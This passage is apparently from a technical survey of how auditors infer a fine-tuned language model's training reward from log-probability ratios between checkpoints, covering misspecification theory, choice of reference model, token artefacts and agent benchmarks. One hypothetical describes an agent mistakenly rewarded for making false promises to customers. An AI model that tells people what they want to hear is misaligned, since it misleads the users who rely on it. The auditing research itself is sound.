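Unlike the multiplicative updates, plain policy gradients multiply each response's advantage by its probability, so the policy learns rare responses slowly, as in the earlier example of two correct answers. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) derives this extra factor for policies in which every response has its own logit.

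In the three-response example, the reference model's average reward is 0.7, so the advantages of A, B and C are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. Multiplying these by the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives logit changes proportional to −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26. After this first update, the inferred reward steps from A to B and from B to C are in the ratio 0.44 to 0.17, so the investigator would think the first step mattered 2.6 times as much as the second, although the true steps are equal.

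The inferred rewards can also be in the wrong order. If the reference probabilities are 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01, the first update raises B's logit by 0.24 units and C's by only 0.015, although C earns twice the reward. Enough further training would correct this, but *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) shows that the delay can be exponential in the worst case. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) proposes an update without the extra factor, partly because a nearly deterministic policy otherwise adapts slowly when its rewards change. A language model trained in several stages could have the same problem, and its log-ratios would then still reflect an earlier reward.

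The distortion follows an exact rule in this simple setting. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that, at any moment, the rate of change of $v = \exp(-\text{logit})$ for a response depends on the response only through its reward. Throughout training, the difference between two responses in how much $v$ has changed is therefore proportional to the difference in their rewards. The table shows plain-gradient training without a penalty, starting from the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

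| Probabilities of A, B and C | Reward steps from log-ratios | Reward steps from changes in $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.280, 0.340, 0.380 | 0.70 and 0.52 | 2 and 2 |
| 0.200, 0.300, 0.500 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 3 and 3 |
| 0.137, 0.235, 0.628 | 1.05 and 1.39 | 4 and 4 |

The log-ratios first understate the step from B to C relative to the step from A to B, then give the right proportions by coincidence, then overstate the step from B to C. So an investigator cannot correct for the bias by assuming that rare responses always look worse than they are. The changes in $v$ give the right proportions in every row, but this method needs exact gradients, no penalty and a separate logit for every response. In a large network, responses share weights, so an update to one changes many others.

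Real training also estimates gradients from samples, which adds randomness. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out that an improbable action receives a large logit update when the policy samples it. But a response with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 samples. Two runs with the same reward could therefore give that response quite different log-ratios.

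An investigator who reads a low log-ratio as a low reward assumes that the model produced the response during training and received a low reward for it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this kind of mistake in robots that learn from people. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

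In simulated navigation tasks, Freedman and colleagues found that giving the robot a wrong list of the person's options usually did not change the policy it chose. The worst failures came when the list included the best option, which the person did not have, and also omitted some options the person did have. An investigator who counts every possible text as an option makes only the first mistake. In the simulations, that mistake alone tended to leave the robot less certain than it should have been.

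### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate ask in general how far an agent can depart from the assumed link between reward and behaviour before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They analyse three versions of that link:

- *Optimality*: the agent takes only actions with the highest value. This corresponds to $\beta = 0$.
- *Boltzmann rationality*: the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, where the value assumes perfect choices from then on.
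- *Maximum causal entropy*: the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for spreading its probability across actions, like the agents of Cao and colleagues.

The maximum-entropy agent is the closest to a fine-tuned language model, because a non-uniform reference model only adds $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the reward at each step. For a single choice among complete responses, the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy agents are the same.

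Skalse and Abate prove that the plain optimality assumption is not robust to any error. An observer who relies on it must treat everything the agent ever does as one of the best options. A language model gives every response some probability, so an auditor who assumed that a model trained without a penalty was exactly optimal would have to conclude that all responses earned the same reward.

Under the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy assumptions, using the wrong temperature $\beta$, the number that sets how strongly behaviour follows reward, rescales the inferred reward but leaves its ranking of policies intact. The same is true of early stopping on the multiplicative path, where the unfinished model is an exact optimum for a different $\beta$. No other departure from these assumptions is guaranteed to preserve the exact ranking of all policies.

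The temperature must also be the same in every state. GRPO with an exact KL penalty breaks this condition, because its effective $\beta$ depends on how often the model solves each problem. The inferred reward for a correct answer is five times as large on a problem that the trained model solves 99% of the time as on one it solves half the time. The inferred rewards still rank the responses to each problem correctly, but comparing them across problems gives wrong results.

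Using the wrong reference model, such as the raw pretrained model instead of the SFT checkpoint, does more harm than using the wrong $\beta$. It adds $\beta$ times the log-ratio between those two models to the inferred reward, and rescaling the reward cannot remove this term.

An observer who only needs to know which policies are best can accept larger departures. Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann assumption then works for any agent that gives every action some probability and the best actions the most. Maximum-entropy agents can fail this condition, because they may prefer an action that leaves many acceptable ways to continue over one that leads to a single, slightly better outcome. For log-ratios over complete responses, a similar condition requires training to have raised the best response's probability by the largest factor. Training with plain gradients can violate this condition,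 as it did when C started at 1%.

### A distance between rewards

The theorems so far treat two rewards as either equivalent or different. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance called STARC to separate small errors from large ones. To compute it, first replace each reward with the smallest reward that potential shaping and redistribution can turn it into. Then scale both results to the same length and take half the straight-line distance between them.

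Rewards at distance 0 rank all policies identically, and rewards at distance 1 rank them in opposite orders. If the distance is small, a change that improves a policy under one reward cannot make it much worse under the other, but if the distance is large, some such change will. A distance of 0.5 is a large error. Skalse and Abate describe rewards that far apart as nearly unrelated, although by their formula 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and rewards at right angles are 0.71 apart.

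For a single prompt, the calculation subtracts the average from the inferred and true rewards, rescales them and compares the results. The model at 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45 has an inferred reward 0.02 from the true one. After the first plain-gradient update, the distance is 0.12, and when C starts at 1% it is 0.48. The calculation weights all responses equally, whereas the optimality gap weights them by how often the model gives them. A model that is wrong only about rare responses can therefore have a tiny optimality gap even though its inferred reward is far from the true one.

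Skalse and Abate use this distance to prove that an arbitrarily small change in the policy can produce almost the largest possible error in the inferred reward. The result covers any rule in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy rules, and it applies to single-turn text as well as to agents. The proof uses rewards too small to change the policy much. With $\beta = 1$, for example, rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 for A, B and C barely move the model from its reference, and the opposite rewards barely move it the other way. No response's probability differs between the two optima by more than 0.007, so a policy change of that size would reverse the inferred reward.

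The reward differences that affect behaviour have to be large, and excluding small rewards does not ensure this by itself. Rewards of 100, 100.01 and 100.02 are large but have the same optimum as 0, 0.01 and 0.02. An auditor can check whether the differences are large enough by comparing the differences between log-ratios with the errors that training might plausibly have left. A small disturbance is unlikely to have reversed the order of two responses whose log-ratios differ by 5, but the auditor should draw no conclusion from the order if they differ by 0.02.

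### Discounting and unpredictable replies

Skalse and Abate prove that assuming a wrong discount factor, however close to the true one, can produce an error of at least 0.5. This theorem mainly concerns agents.

Suppose an agent can either submit its work at once or check it first. We add 1,000 to the reward for starting a check and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the submission that follows. Without discounting, the changes cancel, so training on the new reward would produce the same agent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the subtraction counts as only 990, and checking appears to be worth 10 more. An auditor who assumes the wrong discount factor can therefore reach opposite conclusions about which action the reward favours, depending on which of the equivalent rewards the method selects.

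The second theorem gives the same result for the environment's behaviour. For the file-searching agent, rewards of −98 for finding the file and 100 for an error fit as well as the original 2 and 0, as long as the tool succeeds exactly half the time. If the tool succeeds 51% of the time, the original rewards still make searching worth about 1, but the others make it worth −0.98, which is worse than guessing. A wrong estimate of the success rate can therefore make the inferred reward badly wrong, even if the estimate concerns a single action in a single state. An auditor who knows the training environment exactly may still be unable to predict behaviour in another one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two rewards that fitted the original agent equally well can be at the maximum distance of 1 after the environment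 changes.

These examples depend on enormous rewards that almost cancel. If no step in the checking example could gain or lose more than 10, a discount error of 0.01 would shift the comparison by at most 0.1. The theorems describe the worst case, in which one pair of bad rewards rules out a guarantee, so they do not show that typical errors are large. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem. For example, the discount factor does not affect the choice of policy if only one transition in the environment earns a reward. Any restricted set of rewards must still include the true one.

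Both theorems mostly do not apply to single-turn text. When the whole response counts as one action and the episode then ends, there are no later choices for the response to affect. Skalse and Abate note that the discount factor cannot affect which policies are optimal when actions do not influence the next state. The environment is also known exactly, because it only appends the model's words to the text.

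Discounting can still matter if developers apply it to each token. With a factor of 0.999, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token response counts for 37% of its value. An auditor who assumed no discounting would correctly infer that training favoured shorter correct answers, but would wrongly attribute this to the verifier's scores. This error is limited and predictable, unlike those that the worst-case theorems allow.

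Unless the auditor interprets the log-ratio only as an advantage, they have to ask whether an agent's tools and users behaved as assumed during training.

### When the error stays bounded

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about learning rewards from people. It describes the reward with parameters $\theta$ and chooses the values that make the observed behaviour most probable under an assumed policy.

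Hong and colleagues' first result is still negative. For tasks with continuous actions, they can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed policy but whose recorded actions lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. This person overvalues only the actions in the data and those within a tiny interval around each one. Hong and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to occur naturally.

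Their positive result requires *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as $\theta$ moves away from the value that best explains an action, the log-probability of that action must fall at least as fast as a parabola with curvature $c$. Under this condition, and if the data single out one best $\theta$, the average squared error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\theta} - \theta\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{real policy} \,\|\, \text{assumed policy}),$$

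where the divergence is an average over the states that the real policy visits. For single-turn text, it is the optimality gap divided by $\beta$. A small gap then does limit the error, although the limit shrinks only with the square root of the gap, so halving it requires a gap four times smaller.

Skalse and Abate object that log-concavity is an opaque condition and that real data rarely single out one reward. They also criticise the measure of error, because rewards with similar numbers can rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues themselves give a small navigation problem that violates log-concavity, in which moving up from the centre is the best choice when $\theta$ is low or high, but not in between.

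The condition is easier to interpret for single-turn text. If the reward is $\theta$ times a measurable feature of the response, such as the number of exclamation marks, the curvature is the variance of that feature among the optimal model's responses, divided by $\beta^2$. In the three-response example, suppose the feature is 0, 1 and 2 for the three responses and the true $\theta$ is 1. The $\theta$ that best fits the model, which gives the responses probabilities of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, is 0.76. If the auditor knows that $\theta$ is between 0 and 2, the variance is at least 0.25 and the bound allows an error of up to 0.39. The actual error is 0.24.

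The bound is weak for rare features. If only one response in a million has the feature, the variance is about one in a million, and the bound allows an error of 27 or more. An auditor can therefore trust a conclusion about tone or length, which vary with almost every response, more than one about a behaviour that rarely appears.

Hong and colleagues also bound the effect of a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the environment. Their results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's, despite the apparent conflict, because Hong and colleagues limit the size of the reward and assume a single best fit, which excludes the huge cancelling rewards. The bounds are very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound on the KL divergence is about 167, which rules out almost nothing. The bound grows with the number of actions, and a language model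 has tens of thousands of actions per token. Without discounting, it becomes infinite.

The experiments are more encouraging than these bounds. In three small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about the future, and small differences from the assumed policy led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same pattern appeared in a spacecraft-landing game, including with a policy built from the play of ten people.

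One test in the landing game resembles an unfinished fine-tuning run. Hong and colleagues stopped training the demonstrator at different points and inferred its reward as if training had finished. The error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the divergence between the partly trained and finished policies. However, they gave the inference the correct form of the reward, leaving only the landing pad's horizontal position unknown. An auditor of a language model usually has to guess which features the reward depended on before estimating how much each one counted.

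## Scoring text with a pair of checkpoints

The easiest way to study the effects of fine-tuning is to run both checkpoints over the same text and subtract one set of log-probabilities from the other. This requires no training or labels. But the subtraction always gives a number, so a mistake in the set-up produces a plausible score instead of an error message.

### Choosing the reference

The right reference is the checkpoint that the training penalty kept the model close to. According to Oh and colleagues, this is the pretrained model if RL started directly from it, the SFT checkpoint if there was an ordinary single RL stage, and the previous round's model if the developers trained in repeated rounds. Developers seldom release intermediate checkpoints, so investigators often have to use the pretrained model. Of the five released pairs in the study, only Olmo 3's has a reference from late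 in post-training, a DPO checkpoint.

If the reference checkpoint is too early, the log-ratio also includes everything else that changed between the two checkpoints, such as the chat format and the habit of refusing some requests. Large log-ratios on text unrelated to the suspected objective are a sign of this. If the reference is too late, the log-ratios are close to zero, so small disturbances change their order.

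Oh and colleagues measured how much a wrong reference worsens results. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two puzzle games, which made it the true reference. For each of 64 new puzzles, they sampled 128 attempts and chose the one with the highest average log-ratio. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game in which every move has a predictable result, the attempt chosen with the true reference succeeded on every puzzle. With the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B as reference, the chosen attempt succeeded only 4.1 percentage points more often than a random one. A substitute reference made by averaging the weights of the pretrained and final models closed about 60% of the gap between these two results.

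In the other game, FrozenLake, a move works as intended only 80% of the time. All three references improved on random choice by similar amounts but fell far short of a perfect choice. This fits the earlier derivation, in which the log-ratio measures how good the decisions are and leaves out luck.

Averaging weights is not a reliable fix. When Oh and colleagues tried it with Qwen3.5-9B on customer-service conversations, it mostly made the scores worse at predicting success. A more elaborate merging method called TIES, which resolves conflicts between weight changes, usually improved the scores when the final model made up 20% to 70% of the mixture. However, no training run used the merged model as its reference, so there is no basis for treating a log-ratio against it as the implicit reward of the actual run.

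### Tokenisers and prompt formats

Two checkpoints of the same model normally share a tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, but models from different families do not. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares Llama and Gemma on 85,517 tokens. When the prompt asks for the greatest thing ever in one word, the tokens that score highest in Llama's favour include "Har", "Lib" and "Wis", which look like the beginnings of "Harmony", "Liberty" and "Wisdom". If Gemma's tokeniser has a single token for one of these words and Llama's does not, the fragment will score highly even if both models are equally likely to give the whole word. A fragment near the top of a ranking may therefore reflect only a difference in tokenisers. Adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the word under each model, then comparing the totals, corrects for this.

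Chat models are trained on prompts with special markers around each turn, but a pretrained model may have had little training on these markers. The formula requires the same prompt for both models. Including the markers may make the pretrained model's probabilities erratic, while using plain text gives the chat model a prompt unlike those it was trained on. An investigator can score the text both ways and distrust any conclusion that depends on the format.

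Formatting tokens with extreme scores are another reason for caution. In the comparison with the smallest Gemma 2 model, the token that most favoured Gemma was a pair of asterisks, which begins bold text. It scored −0.51, while "Love" scored −0.39. With the largest Gemma 2 model, the asterisks scored −0.0009 and "Love" scored −0.64, so the formatting habit almost disappeared while the preference for "Love" remained.

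For agents, the investigator should count only the log-ratios of tokens that the model wrote. Tool outputs and user messages belong in the context, but the model did not choose them. The investigator should also check whether truncating long conversations has removed instructions. In their tests of failure prediction, Oh and colleagues shortened conversations longer than 16,384 tokens by removing text from the beginning, where an agent's rules usually are.

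### Rare tokens

The investigator then computes each token's log-ratio, conditioning both models on the same preceding text. This works well for text that at least one model might plausibly write, but badly for scoring the whole vocabulary to find what training favoured most, because the highest and lowest scores may go to junk tokens that neither model would produce.

Suppose training raises a meaningless token's probability from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$ and a sensible answer's from 0.1 to 0.6. The log-ratios are 6.9 and 1.8, so the junk token ranks higher. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* solves this by multiplying the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

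$$\text{score}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\pi(y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The sensible answer now scores 0.63 and the junk token about 0.000000003. Swapping the two models changes only the sign of each score, so the ranking reverses. This is not generally true when the scores are weighted by only one model's probability.

To test this score, the researchers fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model to answer questions about the best thing in the world with one of ten words, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". They trained it on 360 prompt-answer pairs and kept nine prompts for testing. They compared eight scores by counting how many of the ten words were among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

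With the chat format used in training, four scores found all ten words: the weighted score, a version weighted only by the trained model's probability, a related measure based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and a log-ratio that treats every log-probability below −10 as −10. The raw log-ratio did not find all ten. Without that format, the first two scores did equally well, and the researchers preferred the first because it is symmetric.

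This was an easy test. The fine-tuned model answered every test prompt with one of the ten words, so a list of its most probable answers might have revealed much of the change without a reference model. The words came from supervised examples, so there was no reward to recover. The experiment shows that the weighted score can find a large, known change in a model's output.

Weighting also has a drawback, because the weighted score is no longer the implicit reward. Suppose three responses have reference probabilities of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the trained model is exactly optimal with $\beta = 1$. The log-ratios are −0.65, 0.35 and 1.35, which have the same spacing as the rewards. The weighted scores are −0.24, 0.21 and 0.03, so the best response ranks below the second-best because it is still rare. The weighted score is suitable for finding visible changes in behaviour.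 Comparing raw log-ratios among plausible responses is better for finding a rare behaviour that training encouraged, although incomplete training distorts these ratios most for rare responses.

Oh and colleagues tried a different kind of smoothing. They averaged the log-probabilities of each model's $k$ most probable tokens and subtracted one average from the other. This compares how the two models spread their probability at that point, and may leave out the token the agent chose. It did worse than the plain log-ratio at selecting successful attempts and predicting failures, though it was sometimes better at finding the step where an agent went wrong.

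### Adding up or averaging

The sum of the token log-ratios is the log-ratio of the whole response, which the derivation connects to the reward. However, small errors accumulate in the sum. If each token's log-ratio is 0.02 too high, the total is 2 too high for a 100-token response and 10 too high for a 500-token response. A strong correlation between score and length is a reason to suspect accumulated error, although training may also have rewarded length.

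Taking the mean of the token scores removes the advantage that long responses have under a sum, but it can reverse a correct ranking. A response with a total of 6 over 30 tokens has a mean of 0.2, while one with a total of 4 over 10 tokens has a mean of 0.4, so the mean ranks the second response higher. A mean can also hide one decisive token among hundreds of neutral ones. If the sum and the mean rank two responses differently, the investigator should look at the individual tokens to find out why.

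For agents, Oh and colleagues tried 25 combinations of a rule for aggregating token scores within a step and a rule for aggregating step scores within an episode. No combination was best everywhere. For predicting success in airline customer service, taking the maximum within each step and then averaging the steps worked best. For retail customer service, using only the minimum from the last step worked better. They suggest that a retail task often depends on one final action, such as processing a return, while an airline task is a negotiation spread over the conversation. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

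### Comparing responses to the same prompt

The missing term $\beta \log Z$ differs between prompts, so log-ratios can be compared to find differences in reward only between responses to the same prompt. For example, a correct answer to a hard problem can have a much higher log-ratio than a correct answer to an easy one, even though both earned the same reward.

A ranking of responses to different prompts can therefore reflect the difficulty of the prompts instead of the quality of the responses. The investigator can avoid this by scoring several responses to each prompt and comparing scores only within the same prompt. To test whether training rewarded flattery, for example, they can write a flattering and a plain answer to each of 100 questions, then count how often the flattering one scores higher. The two answers should otherwise be similar in length and content, or the difference in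 scores may have another cause.

### A reward that nobody used in training

Llama was not made by fine-tuning Gemma, so there is no training reward for their log-ratio to recover. The log-ratio only describes a reward that would turn one model into the other, and such a reward exists for any two models with the same support. The description is useful only if it predicts something the investigator did not use to construct it.

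*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* provides such evidence. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. The researchers tested ten leading reward models based on Llama or Gemma, using 54 versions of questions about the best or worst thing in the world. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The weighted score shows a similar contrast between the language models themselves. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models.

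The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 human preferences, the difference between the two narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. It took about 100,000 preferences or more to mitigate the difference. A reward model based on Qwen still differed from the other two with that many preferences.

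The contrast between Llama and Gemma therefore reflects differences that persist in models built on them. "Relative preference" would be a clearer name for this contrast than "reward", since the contrast describes how the models differ, not what anyone trained them to do. Even as a description of how they differ, it covers only one-word answers to a narrow set of questions.

### Scoring agents with released checkpoints

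Oh and colleagues used the log-ratio to choose one of an agent's eight attempts at each task. They ran two models on four benchmarks, which covered calling tools in the correct order, online shopping, office tasks such as email and banking, and airline customer service. The table gives the average success rates over the four benchmarks.

| How the attempt was chosen | Gemma 4 (4B) | Qwen3.5 (9B) |
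|---|---|---|
| At random from the eight | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| Single attempt without random sampling | 33.4% | 54.6% |
| Best of three trained reward models | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Best of three confidence scores | 31.4% | 55.8% |
| Log-ratio | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect choice from the eight | 45.4% | 67.5% |

The log-ratio achieved 46% of the possible improvement over random choice for Gemma and 58% for Qwen. Most of its advantage came from shopping and airline service. In shopping, it raised Qwen's success rate from 26.4% to 42%. On the other two benchmarks, neither model did better than with a single attempt without random sampling.

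The reported figures also overstate the log-ratio's performance, because Oh and colleagues chose the best of the 25 combination rules for each model and benchmark using the same results they report. When they used one rule throughout, the log-ratio still had the best average rank of the eight methods, but that rank worsened from 1.50 to 2.44. They chose this rule for its performance on the same tasks, so this test does not show how well the rule would work on new tasks. The paper is also inconsistent about which rule they used.

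In a separate comparison on 100 shopping tasks, with the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the agent, the log-ratio selected a successful attempt 35% of the time. A reward model trained for this shopping environment did so 33% of the time, two tasks fewer, and random choice did so 31% of the time.

The second application was predicting whether a customer-service conversation would succeed. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random successful conversation scores higher than a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four models, the log-ratio averaged 0.78 on airline tasks and 0.67 on retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read and judged the conversations, averaged 0.64 on airline tasks and 0.82 on retail tasks. Some of these numbers are imprecise. For example, one model's airline AUROC depends on only six successful conversations out of 50.

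This application compares different tasks, unlike choosing among eight attempts at the same task. The derivation gives no reason to expect this to work, because the log-ratio leaves out the value of the starting position, which reflects how hard the task is. An agent can make excellent decisions and still fail a nearly impossible task. The log-ratio's success has only been shown empirically on these benchmarks, so an investigator should check it again before relying on it elsewhere.

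With one rule for all models and both kinds of task, the log-ratio's average rank for predicting success worsened from 1.62 to 3.75. It still came second of eight, behind Claude, but was only slightly ahead of a trained reward model, which averaged 4.12.

### Sensitivity to wording

A trained model's log-ratios may also fail to reflect the preferences in its training data. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of learning a reward from the same data. An *explicit reward model* is a language model with an added layer that converts its internal representation of a response into a score. An *implicit reward model* uses $\beta$ times the log-ratio as the score, as in DPO. In each comparison, both reward models started from the same language model and were trained on the same preferences with the same loss function, so only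 the way of computing the reward differed.

They did this with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and repeated each run with three random seeds. The table shows how often the resulting rewards ranked a preferred response above a rejected one.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
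| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worst relative to the explicit ones when the subject was familiar but the wording was new. After training on chat, they did better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues don't explain why.

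A smaller experiment isolated the effect of wording. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models were consistently ranking the paraphrases in the wrong order.

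An example with one-word answers helps explain why. Suppose a model learns to prefer "Yes" to "No", and training changes only the last layer, which has a separate set of weights for each word. Training then changes the weights for "Yes" and "No" but not those for "Sure" and "Never". The probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" may still change, because all the probabilities must add up to one, but they change by the same factor. Their log-ratios therefore stay equal, and the implicit reward gives them the same score. An explicit reward model uses one set of scoring weights for all responses, so if its internal representation of "Sure" resembles that of "Yes", training that raises the score of "Yes" also raises the score of "Sure".

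The ranking can reverse with longer responses. Making one word more probable takes probability from other words that would fit in the same place, often its synonyms. Razin and colleagues derive this effect for a single training step with fixed internal representations. In their experiments, they trained all the weights and got results consistent with it.

They also tested three other explanations. One was that an implicit reward model's task is harder because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. But a model can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin $\delta$ by raising the probability of a correct answer by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that factor is 22,000 and the original probability was $10^{-30}$, the model will still almost never write a correct answer.

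The researchers confirmed this with a task in which a model judges whether a route through a network visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be much harder than checking one. The implicit models never produced a correct route themselves, but they recognised correct routes on new networks 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models.

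Another explanation was that implicit rewards depend on the model's internal representations partway through a response, before its meaning is complete. Training explicit models on these partial representations did not remove the difference. The last explanation was that subtracting the reference model's log-probability causes the problem, but leaving out the reference model did not remove the difference either.

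An investigator can check for this by scoring several paraphrases of every test response. If a flattering answer scores higher than a plain one in only one wording, the result may reflect the wording rather than flattery. The experiments used DPO-type preference training, so they do not show how severe the problem is after PPO or GRPO, where a model learns from many of its own responses. Even when the log-ratios rank paraphrases wrongly, they correctly show how the model's probabilities changed, but that change did not follow the preferences the developers intended to teach.

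### Reading a reward from supervised fine-tuning

SFT has no explicit reward, but Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that it learns one implicitly for every token. They start from a method called inverse soft-Q learning, which looks for Q-values that explain an expert's choices. For text, with no discounting and no extra restriction on the reward, its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\sum_t \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_0)\right].$$

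Here the policy receives a bonus for spreading its probability, so with a temperature of 1, $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Substituting this into the sum gives the log-probabilities of the expert's tokens plus a series of changes in value. As in the earlier derivation, these changes cancel between neighbouring steps. Only $V(s_0)$ remains, and the last term removes it. The objective becomes

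$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

which is what SFT maximises. Each token's log-probability then equals a reward plus the change in value, so it is a potential-shaped version of that reward.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that the expert was pursuing this reward, because the same formula would give a reward for a badly trained model. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most $1/\mu$ times the difference between the model's behaviour and the expert's, where $\mu$ measures the strength of a restriction on the reward. But their equivalence with SFT assumes no such restriction. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the bound grows to infinity, so it gives no guarantee for the reward they extract.

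Log-probabilities alone also make a poor reward for further training. They are never positive, so each extra token tends to lower the total, and a model can improve its score by stopping early. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability assigned by a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT. The result is an ordinary log-ratio with the halfway checkpoint as reference. It measures what the second half of SFT changed, which differs from the reward in their derivation.

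To test this score, the researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 examples, then used the log-ratio as a token-level reward for RL on the same prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, the RL models won between 55% and 67% of comparisons with the SFT models on three sets of prompts. When the reward was the log-probability without the checkpoint's subtracted, the win rates were between 40% and 51%. Giving the whole reward at the end of the response worked less well than giving it token by token, especially for Mistral-7B.

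The choice of reference checkpoint also mattered here, and one about halfway through SFT worked best. An earlier reference made the scores large and variable, and a later one left too little difference between the two checkpoints to learn from.

These experiments show that the log-ratio can be a useful training signal. They do not test whether it matches a reward held by the people or models that wrote the examples, because no such reward was known. The improvement also has a simpler explanation. If the second half of SFT made the model better, rewarding the same changes again may improve it further. Li and colleagues also show one worked arithmetic problem in which the score drops at a wrong number they inserted. The same drop could occur if the model had only learned to predict correct arithmetic.

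### Predicting success and recovering an objective

A score can predict success without containing any information about the training objective. Oh and colleagues also tried to predict success from each model's log-probabilities alone. With the best combination rule for each score, the reference model's log-probabilities gave an average AUROC of 0.695, and the log-ratio gave 0.732. The reference model predates the training whose objective an investigator wants to infer, so most of the log-ratio's advantage over guessing was available without any evidence about that training.

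The log-ratio can also predict the success of a different model. Oh and colleagues used the Gemma checkpoints to score airline conversations by Qwen3.5-9B and got an AUROC of 0.754, slightly higher than the 0.720 from Qwen's own checkpoints. This is useful for monitoring agents, but the Gemma log-ratio was not a record of how Qwen was trained. Both developers probably rewarded competent behaviour, which tends to succeed.

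Conversely, a correctly recovered objective may be a poor predictor of success. If developers accidentally rewarded an agent for telling customers what they wanted to hear, an accurate implicit reward would be high for false promises. The score would look useless if it were judged by how many customers' problems the agent solved, even though an investigator could use it to discover the mistaken reward.

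To test whether the score recovers the reward, researchers need a training run whose reward they know. They should choose the reference, the treatment of rare tokens and the combination rule in advance, then check whether differences in $\beta$ times the log-ratio match differences in reward on new responses to the same prompt. The Sokoban experiment comes closest to this test, because the researchers ran the training themselves and had the true reference. But they checked only whether the highest-scoring attempt succeeded. A score could pass that check on every puzzle and still rank the other 127 attempts in the wrong order.

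## Fitting a reward to outputs or to successive checkpoints

Scoring text with a pair of checkpoints requires the probability each model assigns to each response, but many commercial services return only text. An investigator without these probabilities can still collect responses from both models and train a third model, a *scorer*, to give higher scores to the responses that fine-tuning made more common.

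A scorer can be useful even when the probabilities are available, because an investigator can restrict the fitted reward to a short list of features and read off the weight of each. A log-ratio doesn't show which features account for its value. Razin and colleagues also found that reward models with a scoring layer were more robust to paraphrasing than log-ratios were. However, the fitted reward depends on how the investigator chose the training examples and on what the scorer can represent.

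### Maximum-margin fitting

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, traces the maximum-margin approach to work by Ng and Russell in 2000. In its standard form, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the method looks for weights $w$ under which the expert earns more than every alternative policy by a fixed margin:

$$w \cdot \mu(\pi_E) \ge w \cdot \mu(\pi) + 1.$$

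Here $\mu(\pi)$ lists the average total of each feature under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert.

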